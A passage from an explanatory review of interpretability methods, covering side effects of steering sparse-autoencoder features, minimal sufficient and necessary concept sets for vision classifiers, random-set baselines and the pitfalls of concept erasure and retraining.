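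Mueller and colleagues then set each chosen feature to five times its highest normal activity. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Selectivity is the change for the intended value divided by the sum of the changes for the values of all other concepts. Independence is the corresponding ratio for a concept value, comparing how much its own feature changes its log-odds with how much the features for other concepts do. The table gives averages for autoencoders trained on data where the correlation between two of the concepts was either low (0.1) or high (0.9).

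| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia (low, high) | Selectivity, Gemma (low, high) | Independence, Pythia (low, high) | Independence, Gemma (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.24, 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.84, 0.53 | 0.45, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.43, 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.29, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.42, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.72 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values, so the typical side effect is a little under half the size of the intended one. Some features had much better selectivity, up to 1.29. The correlation in the training data made no consistent difference.

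Each feature causes side effects by itself, because it influences several concepts even though its activity depends on only one. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² of 0.98 or more), so the side effects do not come from features interfering with each other.

One possible reason is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output, as Arad and colleagues found earlier. The single best feature also captures only part of a concept, since predicting a concept well generally took about ten features. The size of the push could also matter, because five times the normal maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own. But the experiment is direct evidence against assuming that features chosen by correlation will change only the concept they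 match.

### Is the kept set necessary, and is it sufficient?

The interventions so far change one concept or feature at a time, so they can miss concepts that substitute for each other. Suppose a photograph shows a road that is both wet and icy. Erasing either concept alone leaves the answer at "yes", so neither seems to matter, but erasing both changes it to "no".

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues therefore search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased, where minimal means that no concept can be dropped without losing this property. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction. For the wet and icy road, "wet road" and "ice" are two separate abductive explanations, and the only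 contrastive explanation contains both.

Strictly, a sufficient set of concepts has to preserve the prediction for every combination of the other concepts. With 200 others, that would take 2²⁰⁰ checks. Canizales and colleagues check only the case where all the others are absent, assuming that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original. They present evidence for this assumption in their models, but it fails for exclusive-or rules. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when exactly one headlight is lit. If both are lit, the answer is "no", and it is still "no" with both erased. Using the single check, we would conclude that neither headlight matters, although erasing just one changes the answer.

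They applied the method to three kinds of image classifier, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, and erased concepts from the classifiers' internal representations. In each of the four cases they analysed most closely, such as cats that a network classified correctly, five or fewer explanations covered all the images under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did.

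However, a single image can have many explanations. For satellite images of lakes that a network misclassified as pasture, one search found over 10,000 sufficient sets per image on average. Passing the sufficiency test is therefore weak evidence for any particular set. Some of the most widely applicable sets are also strange. "Fairy" and "coal" each explained images of annual crops, and one explanation for ships was "boat, sausage, wreck and sea". Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as a sign that the classifier uses spurious cues. Alternatively, erasing "sausage" may also remove other information that lies in the same direction.

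The erasure method can also make a set look more sufficient than it is. One of the three methods changes an embedding only in the directions of the named concepts. If the embedding has 512 dimensions and the vocabulary has 300 concepts, erasing every concept still leaves at least 212 directions unchanged. The prediction may then survive when only a few concepts are kept, partly because of information in those directions that no concept in the vocabulary describes.

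Comparing the kept set with random sets allows for much of this, because the random sets go through the same procedure:

1. Erase the kept set and count how many predictions change.
2. Restore it, erase everything else, and count again.
3. Repeat both steps with, say, 99 random sets of the same size. Replace each kept concept with a random one that has about the same base rate.
4. Check whether the kept set does better than all the random ones. If it were just another random draw, the chance of this would be 1 in 100.
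5. Drop the kept concepts one at a time, and see whether the rest of the set does equally well.

The base rates have to match because erasing a concept does nothing to inputs that lack it. Ice is present in 10% of the photographs and decides the answer in half of those, so erasing it changes 5% of all answers. Erasing a concept that is present in half of the photographs but decides the answer in only a fifth of those would change 10%. Without matching, the more common concept would look twice as important as ice.

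The next table applies the two counts to the slippery-road classifier.

| Kept set | Answers changed by erasing it | Answers changed by erasing everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road, ice | 55% | 0% |
| Wet road, umbrellas | 45% | 5% |
| Umbrellas, ice | 5% | 45% |
| Two unused concepts | 0% | 55% |

The list "wet road, umbrellas" would easily beat most random pairs on both measures, but only because of "wet road". Dropping one concept at a time shows that keeping "umbrellas" is a mistake, since "wet road" alone gives the same 45% and 5%.

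### When the change itself misleads

Any of these tests can fail when the changed input is unlike anything the classifier has seen, because the prediction may change in response to the odd input rather than the concept's removal. A useful precaution is to run the whole procedure without changing any concept. When Canizales and colleagues did this with SPLiCE, an erasure method that first rebuilds the embedding from a few concepts, the rebuilding alone often changed the predictions of VGG19 networks. They dropped SPLiCE for those models, and for the others they used only images whose prediction stayed the same after rebuilding.

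Another difficulty is that it may be impossible to change one correlated concept without changing another. A wing that is no longer red must have some other colour, so erasing only "red wing" describes a bird that cannot exist. Goyal and colleagues' measure assumes that a concept can be changed alone, and they note that this assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other. The experimenter can change such concepts as a group, for example by replacing red with brown, and report one effect for wing colour. For concepts linked by cause and effect, the report should state whether the consequences were allowed to change too, as in LIBERTy, or were held fixed.

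Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs because the new classifier learns from data that never contained the concept, but it measures how well the remaining concepts can replace the removed one, not how much the original classifier relies on it. Suppose a researcher removes "wet road" from the slippery-road list and trains a new classifier on umbrellas and ice to reproduce the old answers. The new classifier can be right 91% of the time because umbrellas stand in for wet roads, so retraining shows a loss of 9 percentage points. Erasing "wet road" in the original classifier changes 45% of the answers. If umbrellas were an exact copy of wet roads, retraining would show no loss, even though the original classifier never uses umbrellas.

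CEBaB compared CausaLM, which trains a new network to represent a text without the concept, with INLP, which removes the concept from the original network's activations. INLP predicted the direction of the effects better for BERT, and Abraham and colleagues suspect that staying close to the original model helps. For GPT-2, however, INLP did no better than a random guess at predicting direction, while CausaLM's error was 0.82.
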